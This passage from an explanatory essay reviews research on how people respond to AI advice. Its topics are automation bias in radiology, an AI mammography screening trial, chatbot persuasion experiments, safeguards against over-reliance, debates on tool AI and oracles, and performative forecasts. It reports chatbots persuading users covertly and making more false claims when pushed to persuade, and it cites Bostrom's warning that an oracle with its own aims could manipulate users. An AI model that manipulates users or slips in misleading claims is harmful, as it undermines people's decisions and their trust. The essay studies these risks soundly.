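| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |
| Doctors in the 2025 trial (estimate) | 90.5% | about 62% | about 29 points |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group had only five members, and they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans on which an AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of their readings as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them.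 Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

The mammography figures probably overstate what would happen in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Also, while some wrong BI-RADS categories would lead to an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, others would hardly change the patient's care.

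### More cancers found in the Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI advice can help comes from the same field. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists needed to read each mammogram, and helped them look for cancers.

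Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The remaining cancers were found between screenings, over the following two years or so. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms. The radiologists also had less to read.

These percentages, together with the rates of cancers found between screenings, imply that radiologists using AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The benefit to the women is less certain. The rate of cancers found between screenings was only slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might not have caused symptoms for years.

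This result is compatible with the two experiments with planted errors, which measured something different. Qazi and Dratsch tested what happens when the advice is wrong, so they made it wrong in 50% and 30% of the test cases. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice from a working product. Some of its radiologists may well have missed a cancer because the software rated the mammogram as low risk, but the overall figures cannot show how often.

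A small calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose correct advice fixes a doctor's mistake in 5 of every 100 cases, and wrong advice causes a mistake in 29 of every 100. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the advice does more good than harm as long as less than about 15% of it is wrong (5 ÷ 34). A specialised tool that developers have tested on one kind of image can keep its error rate below such a limit. An agent that answers any question from any web page may have an error rate below the limit on one topic and far above it on another, and its user can't easily tell which.

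How the hospitals used the software probably mattered too. In the experiments, the AI gave an answer and the doctor could adopt it. In Sweden, it also helped decide where a second radiologist should look, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Advice that tries to persuade

A chatbot can also argue for what it recommends. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

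In the second experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points, even though the model had no access to the petition website. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the model mostly moved people to act on views they already held. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

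In everyday use the effect may be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for their daily tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this shifted their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case had about ten times the effect.

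Part of the reason was that people rarely saw the hidden arguments, which appeared in only 3.4% of conversations and never reached 40% of the people who were supposed to receive them. This is reassuring about political manipulation but less so about medical advice, because a doctor who consults a chatbot has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

Persuasion also complicates the model of harm, which treats *p* and *f* as independent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that the two can rise together. Telling models to use plenty of facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. But for one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The false claims were probably a by-product,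 since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A developer who rewards a model for convincing users could still get advice that is wrong more often and that people follow more often.

### Do warnings, explanations and second opinions help?

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that human review relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. A useful safeguard has to make people reject wrong advice without also making them reject good advice. Most measures that researchers have tested do only part of this.

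Warnings can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that a model can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across 3,208 participants, the warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. But it may make people resist true information too, because it does not identify the false claims.

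Warnings have done less for everyday advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and made estimates from images with an AI's help. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got only a hint of the answer. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this, since the doctors still made many mistakes after 20 hours of training, which is far more than a warning.

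Explanations mainly increase trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be chance. Explanations were useful overall but did not help people catch mistakes. Another study in the 2026 review found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations contained visible contradictions.

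Second opinions from other people have the opposite drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that they made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, so people followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. With a tool that is usually right, such as the Swedish one, second opinions could easily do more harm than good.

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice looks more promising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors and laypeople both deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. In a Chinese study of rare bone and joint diseases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors diagnosed cases first without and then with a model's help. Of 1,680 diagnoses, 435 changed from wrong to right and none from right to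 wrong. The models may have given little bad advice on the cases the doctors already had right. Still, a doctor who has written down a diagnosis has something to compare the advice with.

For serious decisions, asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice is probably the best of these measures. However, the doctor then has to work through the whole case first, so the AI can improve the decision but cannot make it faster. Someone who asks a research agent about an unfamiliar subject may also have no judgement to record.

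### Tool AI and oracles

People were debating whether an AI that only answers is safe long before chatbots became common. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had overlooked the difference between an agent and what he called a "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A much more powerful AI could likewise calculate which action best serves a goal, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. The user could reject a dangerous plan because the software would never carry one out.

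In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar design, the "oracle", which only answers questions. He thought oracles had advantages, since people can restrict them more easily than systems that act in the world. But he warned that an oracle with aims of its own could choose answers that manipulate its users, and that even a truthful one would give great power to whoever controls it. As partial remedies, he suggested limiting answers to a few words or a number, and comparing answers from several oracles built differently. Bostrom also doubted that calling software a tool makes it safe, because a program that searches very widely for a way to reach a goal may find a plan whose dangers its users don't recognise.

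The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that tools tend to become agents even if tools are safer, because agents are more useful. One reason is that a human who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that doesn't. The other is that an AI that can choose its own actions learns and reasons better. It can decide which data to look at, which experiment to run or which calculation to spend more time on, whereas a tool has to work with what people give it.

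The medical trials are most relevant to Karnofsky's proposal, which needs a user who can recognise a bad recommendation. The doctors in Pakistan recognised many of them, so separating advice from action has real value. But they were trained professionals working on cases with a known answer. Karnofsky's tool would also explain its recommendations, and the evidence suggests that explanations make people more likely to follow advice but don't help them spot the mistakes in it. Mistakes would be even harder to spot in a plan too complicated for the user to check.

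Recent products support Branwen's economic argument. Research agents now choose their own searches, and Claude Code, which at first asked before making most changes, now starts in auto mode on several plans. In medicine, people can even argue for removing the human on safety grounds. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which AI alone did better than people, and adding a person to check its work made the results worse. The magazine attributes this partly to experts who tend to override the AI's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate.

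The software in the Swedish trial was somewhere between a tool and an agent. It could not diagnose anyone by itself, but hospitals saved work by letting it influence how many radiologists read a mammogram. When an organisation uses a recommendation to assign staff, the recommendation has consequences before any doctor checks whether it is right. The pressure Branwen describes does not turn every tool into an agent, though, because people also keep some tasks to themselves for reasons other than speed, such as legal responsibility and patients' trust.

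### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Advice can affect what happens even when it is accurate and nobody is being manipulated. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues described mathematically how forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. A traffic app that predicts a jam may prevent it by sending drivers elsewhere. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a model that makes such forecasts as an intervention, like giving patients a drug in a medical trial.

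Suppose 120 people would visit a walk-in clinic on a Monday if nobody published a forecast. A read-only agent starts to predict the number of visitors, and one person stays away for every two it predicts. If the forecast is *F*, then 120 − *F*/2 people come. Each week the agent uses the number who came the week before as its forecast.

| Week | Forecast | People who come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 |
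| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 |
| Once the forecast settles | 80 | 80 |

The first forecast, 120 patients, would have been correct if the agent had not published it. Because it was published, only 60 patients came, and a clinic that had arranged staff for 120 would have had twice as many as it needed. After a few more weeks the forecasts settle at 80, the only number that remains correct after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable.

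A stable forecast can still be a bad one. If an agent predicts that a small bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast then looks accurate, although the bank might have survived without it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a related result about well-calibrated models, meaning those for which events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Such a model can still make the largest possible errors, because its own forecasts have made the outcomes hard to predict. For instance, a forecast of 50% might lead people to act in ways that make the outcome a coin toss, when a different forecast would have made it nearly certain.

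Checking an agent's past accuracy is therefore not enough when many people act on its forecasts. The clinic could learn more by publishing the forecast only in randomly chosen weeks and comparing visitor numbers between weeks with and without it. It would then know how many people the forecast keeps away, though patients would have to do without the forecast in some weeks.
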